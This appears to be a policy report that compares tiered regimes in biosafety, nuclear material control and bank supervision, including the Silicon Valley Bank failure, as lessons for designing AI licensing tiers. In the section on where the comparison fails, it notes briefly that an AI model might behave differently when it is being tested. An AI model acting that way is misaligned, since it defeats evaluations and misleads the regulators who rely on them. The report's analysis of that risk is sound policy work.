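The main US manual is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. It is advisory, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation. It recommends biosafety levels for particular activities with each organism, but only as a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment.

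For example, the table compares CDC's guidance on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* with the revised advice in CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024).

| Work with the virus | Earlier guidance | Minimum since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests on patients' samples | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
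| Concentrating virus from wastewater | BSL-2 room with one-way airflow, plus BSL-3 precautions | BSL-2 |
| Growing the virus in cells | BSL-3 | BSL-2 |
| Infecting animals | Animal BSL-3 | Animal BSL-2 |

Under the earlier guidance, a hospital could test samples in its ordinary laboratory but needed a BSL-3 laboratory to grow the virus. Many routine tests use inactivated samples or extracted genetic material, whereas growing the virus produces much more of it in a form that can infect people.

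The revised guidance gives no reason for the lower levels. By 2024 most people had some immunity and doctors had vaccines and treatments, so an accidental infection was less likely to start a serious outbreak. If that was the reason, the required level fell mainly because circumstances had changed, rather than the virus. The required level for an AI model could likewise fall if software companies fix the flaws it can exploit.

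CDC also limited how far laboratories may apply the lower levels. In March 2025 it specified which pathogens the guidance covers, and laboratories that work with a new coronavirus still have to do their own detailed assessment. Even with SARS-CoV-2, they have to consider extra precautions if they genetically modify the virus or work with large volumes of it.

### Why WHO dropped the fixed link

Many countries have used the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual* to write their own codes of practice. Earlier editions classified organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. According to the fourth edition (2020), this led people to believe, wrongly, that an organism's risk group directly determined the biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

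The 2020 edition replaced the fixed link with three sets of measures. *Core requirements* apply to all work with biological agents. *Heightened control measures* are added for a particular risk, such as a safety cabinet for a procedure that produces airborne droplets. *Maximum containment measures* are for the very few kinds of work where an escape could be catastrophic.

A laboratory first estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. If the risk is too high, the laboratory adds measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, or does not do the work. WHO illustrates this with an unnamed agent that spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment:

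- Analysing an inactivated sputum sample carries a very low risk and needs only the core requirements.
- Growing less than 50 millilitres to identify the strain carries a high risk, which a safety cabinet reduces to low or medium.
- Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air also carries a high risk. Even with a safety cabinet and respirators, a medium risk remains.

Cost was one reason for the change. WHO argued that flexible measures make better use of limited resources than matching each risk group to a biosafety level, and most clinical and diagnostic laboratories need only the core requirements. A fixed link could make a poor country build an expensive laboratory for a safe test. It could also leave a laboratory with too little protection for growing a milder organism in large volumes.

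The core requirements resemble the common floor proposed earlier for AI licensees. WHO's attention to the procedure is more useful in deciding whether tiers should depend on capability evaluations. A developer may not know what a new model can do, but it knows when it is about to switch off the model's safeguards or connect the model to the internet. A law could require stricter isolation for those activities whatever the model's tier. OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests would have triggered that requirement before they started, because the company had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

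WHO's approach also lets each organisation decide, within national law, how much risk to accept, and this weakness matters more for AI. WHO warns organisations not to accept more risk simply to save money, and a laboratory also has a direct reason to be careful because its own staff would probably be infected first. The staff of an AI company would bear very little of the harm if their model attacked another company. A licensing law should therefore have the regulator, not the developer, set the acceptable risk.

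WHO expects staff competence to have the greatest influence on the likelihood of an accident. It cites a review in which human factors caused most of the recent laboratory infections and equipment failures caused fewer. None of the AI triggers discussed so far measures competence. It would be better to require training and emergency drills of every licensee than to accept them as grounds for a lower tier, because a company can easily claim its staff are competent and a regulator would struggle to check.

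### Tier 1 select agents

The US rules on select agents are binding, unlike the biosafety manual. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Anyone who wants to hold one must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture and accept inspections, with exceptions such as laboratories that only diagnose patients. The FBI checks each person who will have access to the agent.

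The most dangerous select agents are in Tier 1, which includes the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The select agent regulations add several duties for organisations that hold them:

- They must assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep monitoring that person afterwards.
- They need at least three security barriers and a system that detects intruders.
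- Guards or police must normally be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they do.
- They must run an occupational health programme and give staff yearly briefings on insider threats.

These tiers address theft and misuse, so they do not always match biosafety levels. The anthrax bacterium is in Tier 1, although BSL-2 is enough for routine tests on patients' samples. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, which limits the damage from an accident, but someone could spread its spores deliberately. An AI law could likewise use separate tiers for theft and for accidents. A model that is likely to attack other systems during tests needs strong containment even if thieves would gain little from its weights.

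Select agents are the organisms and toxins on a published list, which officials must review at least every two years. A laboratory can quickly check the list to see whether the rules apply, but the list may omit an organism that somebody has just created.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal policy on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. SciSure's *Biosafety Risk Assessment* (2024, updated 2026) describes a new federal policy that replaces a list of pathogens with a definition based on consequences. Federally funded institutions need a review body and a named contact. SciSure sells software for managing these duties, so a drafter borrowing the definition should work from the policy itself.

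A definition based on consequences can cover a new organism, but someone has to predict what the organism would do. Drafters of AI laws face much the same choice between a compute threshold, which a developer can look up, and a capability threshold, which requires a judgement about harm.

### Categories of nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear activities in the United States, divides special nuclear material (SNM) into three categories. SNM consists of plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which has more than the natural share of about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, and the last column summarises the main security rules for fixed sites.

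| Category | Amounts that qualify | Typical security |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more | Armed response team, several physical barriers, searches of people who leave |
| II | More than 500 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 1 kg of uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more; or at least 10 kg of uranium-235 enriched to between 10% and 20% | Secure storage, alarms, screening of people with unescorted access |
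| III | More than 15 g of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more; or larger amounts at lower enrichment | Controlled area, with someone to detect and respond to intruders |

The categories depend on both the amount of uranium-235 and how enriched the uranium is. Suppose three companies each hold 10 kg of uranium-235. The first has it in 200 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, which is Category III. The second has it in 67 kg enriched to 15% (Category II), and the third in 40 kg enriched to 25% (Category I). The third company has the least uranium but needs the most security, because its uranium would need the least further enrichment for use in a weapon.

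The NRC also adds up different materials. A licensee reaches Category I when:

uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium) ≥ 5,000 grams

Here uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20%. If a company has 3,000 grams of this uranium-235 and 900 grams of plutonium, either amount alone would put it in Category II. Together they count as 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 grams, which puts the company in Category I.

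Some duties apply in every category. For gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium, NRC's *§ 76.113 Formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material* and *§ 76.117 Special nuclear material of low strategic significance* list the rules for Category I and for Category III, the lightest. Both lists include the sections on keeping records and reporting lost or stolen material, duties that would reveal a problem.

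The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a graded approach to physical protection, in which a government considers the current threat, how attractive the material is to thieves, its physical nature, and the consequences of theft or sabotage. The IAEA uses the same 2 kg and 5 kg thresholds for Category I. But a government may move highly radioactive spent fuel down one category because anyone who tried to carry it away would receive a dangerous dose, a protection that model weights lack.

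Reactor licensing has also become more graded. The NRC wrote its older rules mostly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. On March 25, 2026, the agency affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative based on risk analysis, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule took effect on April 29, as the NRC (2026) announced in the Federal Register. It covers designs that use other technologies and introduces security requirements graded by risk.

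Part 53 relies more on an applicant's analysis than fixed rules do, so the regulator needs staff who can check that analysis. Checking is easier for reactors than for AI models because engineers have studied reactor physics for decades. Part 53 is also a voluntary alternative, which lets applicants choose the cheaper set of rules. An AI law that copied this feature would have to make sure both sets gave equal protection.

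### The covert purchases of radioactive material

Hospitals, factories and researchers use radioactive sources that come under a different scale, from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The main worry is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. If D is the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone, the three dangerous categories are:

- Category 3: from D up to 10D
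- Category 2: from 10D up to 1,000D
- Category 1: 1,000D or more

Two sources of 6D are each in category 3, but a buyer who gets both has 12D, a category 2 quantity.

For *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether a buyer could do this. They set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises and applied for licenses to hold a source just below the category 2 threshold. Officials who visited two of the sites refused a license after questioning the companies. In the third case, an official accepted the company's assurances and approved the application.

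The investigators ordered one source with the real license. They then altered a copy of the license and used it to order a second source from another manufacturer, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Both sellers were ready to deliver, and together the sources would have reached category 2, but the investigators did not complete either purchase.

For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators used forged licenses to buy category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two US sellers, then refused the shipments on delivery so that the material was sent back. GAO concluded that a criminal might have been able to collect a category 2 quantity this way. NRC reported that a third order failed because somebody spotted the forgery. GAO also described a foreign seller who checked a forged license with the state regulator, although US rules did not require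 it.

The orders succeeded because the controls were lighter for category 3 quantities. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must verify a license with the regulator or through an online system, while a category 3 seller can accept a copy of the license. The national tracking system also covers only categories 1 and 2, so it would not have shown that one company was buying from two sellers.

Checking each license would have exposed the forgeries, but it would not necessarily stop someone from using a genuine license twice. To prevent that, the regulator has to compare what the buyer already holds with what the license allows. NRC officials told GAO that licenses were too complex to make this comparison fully automated.

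The NRC has not closed the gap. Its commissioners split 2–2 in 2009 on whether to track category 3 sources, and another 2–2 tie in March 2024 blocked a draft rule on verifying licenses. GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open in March 2026. The NRC did update its guidance for site visits to unknown applicants in 2019, and that guidance includes questions about whether applicants can keep the material secure.

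The dispute is partly about which harms should count. The NRC considers immediate deaths and health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO also counts economic damage, which it expects to reach billions of dollars, and deaths during an evacuation. In 2019 an accident at the University of Washington with less than a category 3 quantity cost $156 million. If a drafter sets AI tiers by the number of possible deaths, a model that might cripple a payment system could likewise end up in the lowest tier.

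### Adding up compute

An AI developer could split its computing in the same way. Suppose a license is required above 10²⁶ FLOP and a company rents 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from each of four cloud providers for one model. The model takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but each provider sees less than half the threshold. If the company also rented through four subsidiaries, the providers might miss the connection even if they compared records.

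A law should therefore define the total by model and by corporate group. It should make the regulator responsible for calculating the total, because no single provider can see every order. Providers would have to report large orders well below the licensing threshold, since a register that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss all four orders in the example. They would also have to confirm licenses with the regulator instead of accepting a document from the customer.

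Compute is simpler to add up than nuclear material, which requires a formula for converting amounts of one isotope into equivalent amounts of another. But the NRC can measure a company's plutonium at any time, whereas a regulator can't determine from a finished model how much compute went into it. The regulator would depend on records from the developer and its compute providers, and could easily miss computation on chips the developer owns.

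Capabilities are much harder to add than quantities of nuclear material. A regulator could test likely combinations of a developer's models, but it has no weighting factor, like the NRC's 2.5, for adding their capabilities together.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An inspector can establish uranium's isotope, enrichment and mass before anyone issues a license, and the 5 kg threshold means the same thing from year to year. Training compute is also measurable, but a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model. An AI model might also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with uranium.

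Inventories also protect nuclear material better than they could protect a model. If someone steals 100 grams of plutonium, the next inventory should reveal the loss. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. Pathogens pose a similar problem, because someone can take a tiny sample and grow more. This is a reason to adopt the controls on Tier 1 staff, who must pass suitability checks before they get access, rather than rely on inventories.

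Biologists usually classify organisms from evidence about past infections, including how they spread, how many patients died and whether treatment worked. A new AI model has no such record. Its predecessors provide some evidence, as related viruses do for a new virus, but a model trained with more compute or a new method may have abilities that none of them had.

In biosafety, scientists often handle uncertainty about an agent by working under stricter precautions until they know more about it. When information about specimens is missing, WHO recommends caution, with staff treating all of them as potentially infectious, but it does not prescribe a particular biosafety level. Laboratories should ask for whatever evidence exists, such as the patient's medical details, the death rate and where the sample came from. Authorities can also issue temporary instructions during an outbreak.

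CDC's early guidance on SARS-CoV-2 applied this caution by reserving BSL-3 for riskier work, such as growing the virus, and allowing routine tests at BSL-2. It did not require BSL-4, the highest level, for everything. One reply to the dependence argument proposed placing every untested AI model under all top-tier duties, which would be stricter than CDC's approach to a new virus that was killing people around the world.

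A closer equivalent would require strict weight security and containment for a new model from the start, let a small team test it, and prohibit wider use until the results were available. The developer could supply its planned compute, training data and the test results of earlier models as the equivalent of a patient's medical history.

The regulator would still need capability evaluations to decide when to relax the restrictions, and those are less reliable than evidence from thousands of infected patients. The decision might also take years. CDC did not lower the biosafety level for growing SARS-CoV-2 until almost five years after the virus appeared, and an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times by then.

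## Bank tailoring and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, less than five years after Congress relaxed the rules for banks of its size. It served technology start-ups and their investors and had tripled its assets in two years. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023 and released preliminary findings from a second review in September 2026. The two reviews differ on whether the lighter rules slowed supervisors.

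### The $50 billion line and the four categories

US bank regulation already had tiers before 2018. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly), stress tests, and plans for winding up a failed company. Several of the heaviest rules applied only above $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review.

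In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed did this in 2019 through a framework it calls tailoring. The main texts, both in the Federal Register, are *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) and a companion rule on capital and liquidity, *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019).

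Most of the differences in liquidity duties come from one ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow expected in a 30-day stress

A bank passes at 100%. A second test, the net stable funding ratio (NSFR), checks whether a bank has enough dependable funding for its assets over a year. Some banks face reduced versions that require only 85% or 70% of the full amount.

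The capital rules differ mainly in how they treat unrealised losses, which arise when a bond loses value while the bank still holds it. The wholesale funding in the table is short-term money from financial institutions and similar lenders, who can withdraw it quickly.

| Category | US companies covered, from $100 billion in assets | Capital | Liquidity | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks | Strictest ratios plus a surcharge; some unrealised losses count | Full LCR and NSFR | By the Fed and by the company, every year |
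| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Strictest ratios without the surcharge; some unrealised losses count | Full LCR and NSFR | By the Fed and by the company, every year |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Simpler ratios; company may leave unrealised losses out | Full, or 85% if wholesale funding is below $75 billion | By the Fed every year, by the company every two years |
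| IV | All others | Basic ratios; company may leave unrealised losses out | None, or 70% if wholesale funding reaches $50 billion | By the Fed every two years |

### The bank's growth and the run

The dates below come mostly from the Fed's 2023 review. The figures for March 8 come from The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

| Date | What happened |
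|---|---|
| 2019 | The bank has $71 billion in assets and the lighter supervision that the Fed gives regional banks |
| Spring 2020 | Its foreign exposure passes $10 billion, which would have triggered the heaviest rules under the old system |
| February 2021 | It enters Category IV and the Fed's large-bank supervision |
| November 2021 | A new supervisory team issues six findings on liquidity |
| End of 2021 | Assets exceed $211 billion |
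| May 2022 | Supervisors issue urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| Summer 2022 | Category IV liquidity stress tests become compulsory for the bank |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding on how the bank models interest-rate risk |
| March 8, 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion after-tax loss on securities and a plan to raise capital |
| March 9 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
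| March 10 | Management expects another $100 billion to leave; California's regulator closes the bank |

Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its deposit money in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

The bank's assets grew by about 72% a year between 2019 and 2021, and its tier lagged behind its growth because it moved into Category IV only when its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion. According to *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, a merger application that the Fed approved in June 2021 listed the parent company's assets at $142 billion, and an October application listed the bank's at $188 billion. The bank was therefore almost twice the size of the threshold when the new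 team issued its first liquidity findings.

The transition periods added further delay. A company that crossed $100 billion by the end of September became subject to the Fed's stress test on January 1 of the second calendar year afterwards. For Silicon Valley Bank, that date fell in 2023, but the Fed tested Category IV companies only in even-numbered years, so the bank's first test would have come in 2024. Any extra capital required as a result would have been due that October, more than three and a half years after the bank entered Category IV.

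### How the bank would have measured under the old rules

Federal Reserve staff used Silicon Valley Bank's own reports to calculate how it would have done if Congress and the Fed had kept the earlier rules. They assumed the Fed would also have finalized the NSFR, which was still a proposal when tailoring began.

| Requirement | Category IV rules in March 2023 | Earlier rules | How the bank would have measured |
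|---|---|---|---|
| LCR | None yet; 70% version due in late 2023 | 100% | Fail: 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| NSFR | None yet; 70% version due in late 2023 | 100% | Pass |
| Main capital ratio | Unrealised losses left out | Losses on securities available for sale counted | 10.4% instead of 12.1% at the end of 2022 |
| Supplementary leverage ratio | None | 3% | Pass |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Every quarter | Every month | The bank failed the tests it ran |
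| Fed stress test | First in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Unknown |
| Company-run stress tests | None | Twice a year | Unknown |

The bank would have failed the full LCR, with a ratio below 100% in every month from March 2022 to February 2023 and a low of 73% in September. The Yale Program on Financial Stability used public accounts to estimate a ratio of 75% for the end of 2022, according to Finadium. The Fed's figure of 91% is probably more accurate because it uses data that only supervisors had, but the bank fails on either figure. It would have passed the 70% version due in late 2023.

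The old capital rule would have done less. It would have cut the bank's capital by $1.9 billion and left the main ratio at 10.4%, well above the 7% total of the basic minimum and buffer, so the bank would have appeared well capitalised under either version of the rule. The old rule covered only securities that the bank classed as available for sale, not those it said it would hold to maturity. Across the whole portfolio, unrealised losses exceeded the bank's capital, according to findings reported by The Tribune.

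An earlier Fed stress test might also have missed the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed Treasury rates would fall, but the bank lost money because they rose. The company-run tests were more promising, since the bank would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses. But its managers had changed their risk assumptions when the results looked bad and removed protection against rising rates, so they might have chosen easy scenarios.

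The Fed's staff added that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the heavier rules. In that case, the LCR might never have applied. Companies near securities-law thresholds did much the same, as described earlier.

### Whether more liquid assets would have stopped the run

Full compliance with the LCR would not have given Silicon Valley Bank enough liquid assets to cover the run. In February 2023 its ratio was 83% and its shortfall was about $14 billion, which implies projected outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days. A bank at exactly 100% would have held that much in liquid assets. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The total of $140 billion is about $60 billion more than a bank at 100% would have held.

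A bank in that position could still borrow from the discount window, the Fed's lending facility for banks, but Silicon Valley Bank was not operationally ready to do so. The stricter liquidity rule alone would therefore probably not have saved the bank once the run had begun.

A better argument for the old rules is that they might have made the bank act a year before the run. Under the full LCR, it would have been in breach by March 2022, soon after its unrealised losses began. It would have had to publish the ratio every quarter and find more liquid assets, perhaps by selling securities at a smaller loss than it later took. If it had done this in spring 2022, it might not have needed the announcement of March 8, 2023. But nobody can show that it would have acted in time, and publishing a poor ratio could itself have frightened depositors.

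The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient. The evidence supports that fairly well. The 2018 and 2019 changes certainly weakened the rules for the bank, but it is uncertain whether it would have survived under the old ones.

### What supervisors knew

Critics of the tailoring explanation argue that supervisors already had the information they needed. In June 2022 a Federal Reserve report listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. On February 14, 2023, staff used the bank as an example when they briefed the Fed's governors on rising interest rates. The Fed's reviewers found that staff had identified, analysed and escalated the relevant risks but had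 not considered the possibility of an extremely fast run.

Supervisors had also told the bank about many of its problems. A Federal Reserve list shows 31 open findings when the bank closed, 12 of them urgent. Six were about liquidity, only one was about modelling interest-rate risk, and more than a third were about information technology and data security. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when the bank failed.

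Silicon Valley Bank's size affected how closely supervisors examined it. In a September 2022 presentation, senior staff were told that the bank was in the lowest group for examination resources. A month earlier, managers of large-bank supervision had discussed unrealised losses, but only at banks in a joint capital examination, which excluded Silicon Valley Bank because of its size. Placing a licensee in a lower tier can therefore reduce both its duties and the information a regulator gathers about it.

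On average, each Fed supervisor also had about 41% more banking assets to watch in 2022 than in 2016, because assets grew by 37% while the supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

### The dispute over the supervisors' delay

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), which attributed the failure to the bank's managers and directors, to supervisors who underestimated its problems and were slow to get them fixed, and to the combination of tailoring and a less assertive supervisory stance. In his cover letter, Barr also acknowledged that the failure had systemic consequences that the tailoring framework did not account for.

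The claim about supervisory stance rests largely on staff interviews. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a formal agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it. Staff also recalled that senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" the stricter standards before the bank reached $100 billion. The Fed had no plan for the handover between supervisory teams, and staff described a "cliff effect" when the bank passed that threshold.

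These accounts are plausible and fairly specific, but staff interviewed after a failure can shift blame to their superiors. The bankregblog post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the review's most interesting conclusions its most nebulous. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. Rising rates did cause the losses, but they cannot explain why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed, because other banks faced the same rates.

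Michelle Bowman, who later took over Barr's role, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports her summary of the preliminary findings, which were that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. They delayed acting because of a longstanding culture of risk aversion, in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain, and because nobody was sure who had authority to decide. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, who led supervision until October 2021, caused the delays.

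Both reviews came from people with a stake in the answer. The Fed's own staff carried out the first, which the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes as rushed and limited in scope. On the second, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleges that Starling has deep connections to Quarles and notes that Bowman herself voted for the 2019 rules. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) quotes the lead investigator's promise to focus on "facts, not politics".

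The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman summarised it. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary work as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Starling's work has therefore added more interpretation than new evidence so far.

The two accounts also cover partly different periods. Officials' reluctance to apply stricter standards early can explain light supervision before February 2021, when the bank was still below the Category IV threshold. It explains inaction after March 2022 less well, because the bank had by then been in Category IV for a year, and Starling's explanation fits that period better.

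Tailoring may have mattered even there. If staff would act only when certain, a clear breach of a legal minimum would have given them that certainty, and under the old rules the bank would have breached the full LCR by March 2022. Without that requirement, supervisors had to argue from internal stress tests, whose assumptions the bank could change. The rules and the culture could therefore have caused the delay together, which Bowman's summary does not rule out.

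### Threshold changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have mostly moved toward higher thresholds and lighter requirements since the failure. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the asset threshold for its strictest governance standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports that this would cut the number of covered organisations from 31 to five. The agency would keep its power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with complex operations or heightened risk. A national bank with Silicon Valley Bank's assets would be covered only if supervisors chose to use that power.

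In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed changes to capital rules for banks of all sizes. The main capital requirement would fall by 4.8% in total for Categories I and II and by 5.2% for Categories III and IV, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Barr, still a governor, cast the Fed's only vote against the proposals.

One part of the package would tighten the rules. EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* explains that certain large banks would have to count unrealised gains and losses on some securities in their capital. This would reverse part of the 2019 relief and correct one of the measurements that made Silicon Valley Bank look safer than it was.

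The Fed has also been reviewing the tier boundaries. In June, Walker (2026) reported in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that changes to the thresholds could ease requirements for six banks. On October 6, Bowman said the Fed would consider proposals later in the year to update its fixed-dollar thresholds, then adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth. It would consider wider changes to tailoring separately, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The Fed was still considering the five-year adjustments on December 1, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on her testimony to Congress.

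Indexing the threshold to the size of the economy would help a bank that grows only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew by 5% a year in dollar terms, a $100 billion threshold would rise to about $128 billion after five years. Indexing would make little difference to a bank growing by 72% a year, which would pass $128 billion about five months after passing $100 billion.

Bowman is changing supervision as well. Examiners now report unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors each month, and five regional leaders will take charge of supervision across the country. According to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, she thinks committees gave staff an excuse not to act and that examiners spent too much time on minor procedural faults. She has also trimmed the supervisory staff, which could make it harder to follow up on what examiners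 find.

### How far the case applies to AI licensing

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is evidence about where to set tiers and what to measure, but it is little evidence about whether to have tiers at all. Dodd-Frank was also tiered, so the dispute is between a stricter tiered regime and a looser one. Even if all banks above $100 billion had faced uniform requirements, Silicon Valley Bank would have grown for years below that threshold.

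Size was a poor guide to Silicon Valley Bank's fragility. The bank was in the correct regulatory category based on its accounts, but none of the five measures used to set the categories directly captured its uninsured deposits or its exposure to rising interest rates. Wholesale funding came closest, but the bank didn't pass the $50 billion threshold for that measure until December 2022. A revenue or spending threshold for AI developers could fail in the same way, because neither revenue nor spending shows how well a company protects its model weights or contains its AI agents.

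Silicon Valley Bank's fast growth also showed the risk of long transitions. In June 2021, the Fed approved its purchase of another bank with $10.5 billion in assets, a month before the new supervisory team was due to take over. This supports the earlier suggestion to hold back a developer's new releases until it meets the duties of its new tier. A developer can also outgrow its tier faster than a bank can. Silicon Valley Bank took two years to triple in size, but a single training run can produce a much more capable model.

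Lighter rules may also change how supervisors behave, although the evidence comes mainly from interviews and Starling disputes part of it. The statute could guard against this with little added burden by stating that a low tier is not a finding of safety and that examiners may ask a developer near a boundary to prepare for the next tier. It could also require that any serious finding go to a senior official if the developer has not fixed the problem within a set period, such as 90 days.

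Better measurement would not be enough. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses and still acted slowly, and an AI regulator could be just as slow to act on an alarming capability evaluation. Limits that apply automatically after certain test results would help, provided the tests are sound.

The comparison with banks is limited mainly by the quality of the data. Banks report assets, deposits and securities in standard formats, so the Fed's staff could calculate a monthly ratio for Silicon Valley Bank under rules that no longer applied to it. No AI regulator could do this for a developer's past models, because companies have no standard way of reporting dangerous capabilities and evaluators disagree about how to score the same test. It would therefore be even harder to settle whether lighter AI duties had contributed to a disaster.

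A bank can also fail because other people lose confidence in it, so regulators have to worry that a public warning will start a run. An AI regulator has less reason to keep a warning quiet, apart from details that would help an attacker. But an AI regulator has no remedy for stolen model weights comparable to a central bank's loans to a bank that is short of cash.

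## Four license designs applied to the same five developers

Drafters have to compare AI licensing laws on invented cases because they cannot test them on past records, which is how the Fed's staff tested bank rules. All developers and figures here are hypothetical except the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. Revenue and spending are 36-month totals.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Training compute | The model |
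|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $60 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | At the frontier; testers cannot rule out a dangerous cyber ability |
| B | $30 million | $12 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Comparable to A's, with the same doubt |
| C | $200 billion | $15 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Well behind the frontier and weaker than free open-weight models |
| D | $400 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Matches last year's frontier, ahead of any open-weight model |
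| E | $15 million | $9 million | A little fine-tuning of an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Processes insurance claims slightly better than the original |

Identifying each design's mistakes requires facts that no regulator would have. Suppose that the models of A, B and D are dangerous, and that those of C and E add nothing to what anyone can already download.

All four designs require a license above 10²⁶ FLOP, so they differ only in what happens above that line:

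- *Uniform duties.* Every licensee has the full duties, including strict weight security, containment, a deep audit and customer monitoring.
- *FRONTIER Act tiers.* A license law borrows the Act's three tiers, and the very large tier counts as full duties.
- *Capability tiers.* A licensee has light duties (incident reports and basic tests) until tests demonstrate a dangerous ability, and full duties after that.
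- *Floor with top tier by default.* Every licensee starts with full duties. One that shows its model is not dangerous drops to the common floor, which still includes basic weight security and containment.

The comparison uses the FRONTIER Act's July 2026 text. Lau and colleagues say Representative Trahan may advance her revision without Representative Obernolte. But the changes they describe would not alter the result for any of the five developers.

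### Where each developer lands

| Developer | Uniform duties | FRONTIER Act tiers | Capability tiers | Floor with top tier by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full duties | Very large tier | Light duties: **false low** | Full duties |
| B | Full duties | Lowest tier: **false low** | Light duties: **false low** | Full duties |
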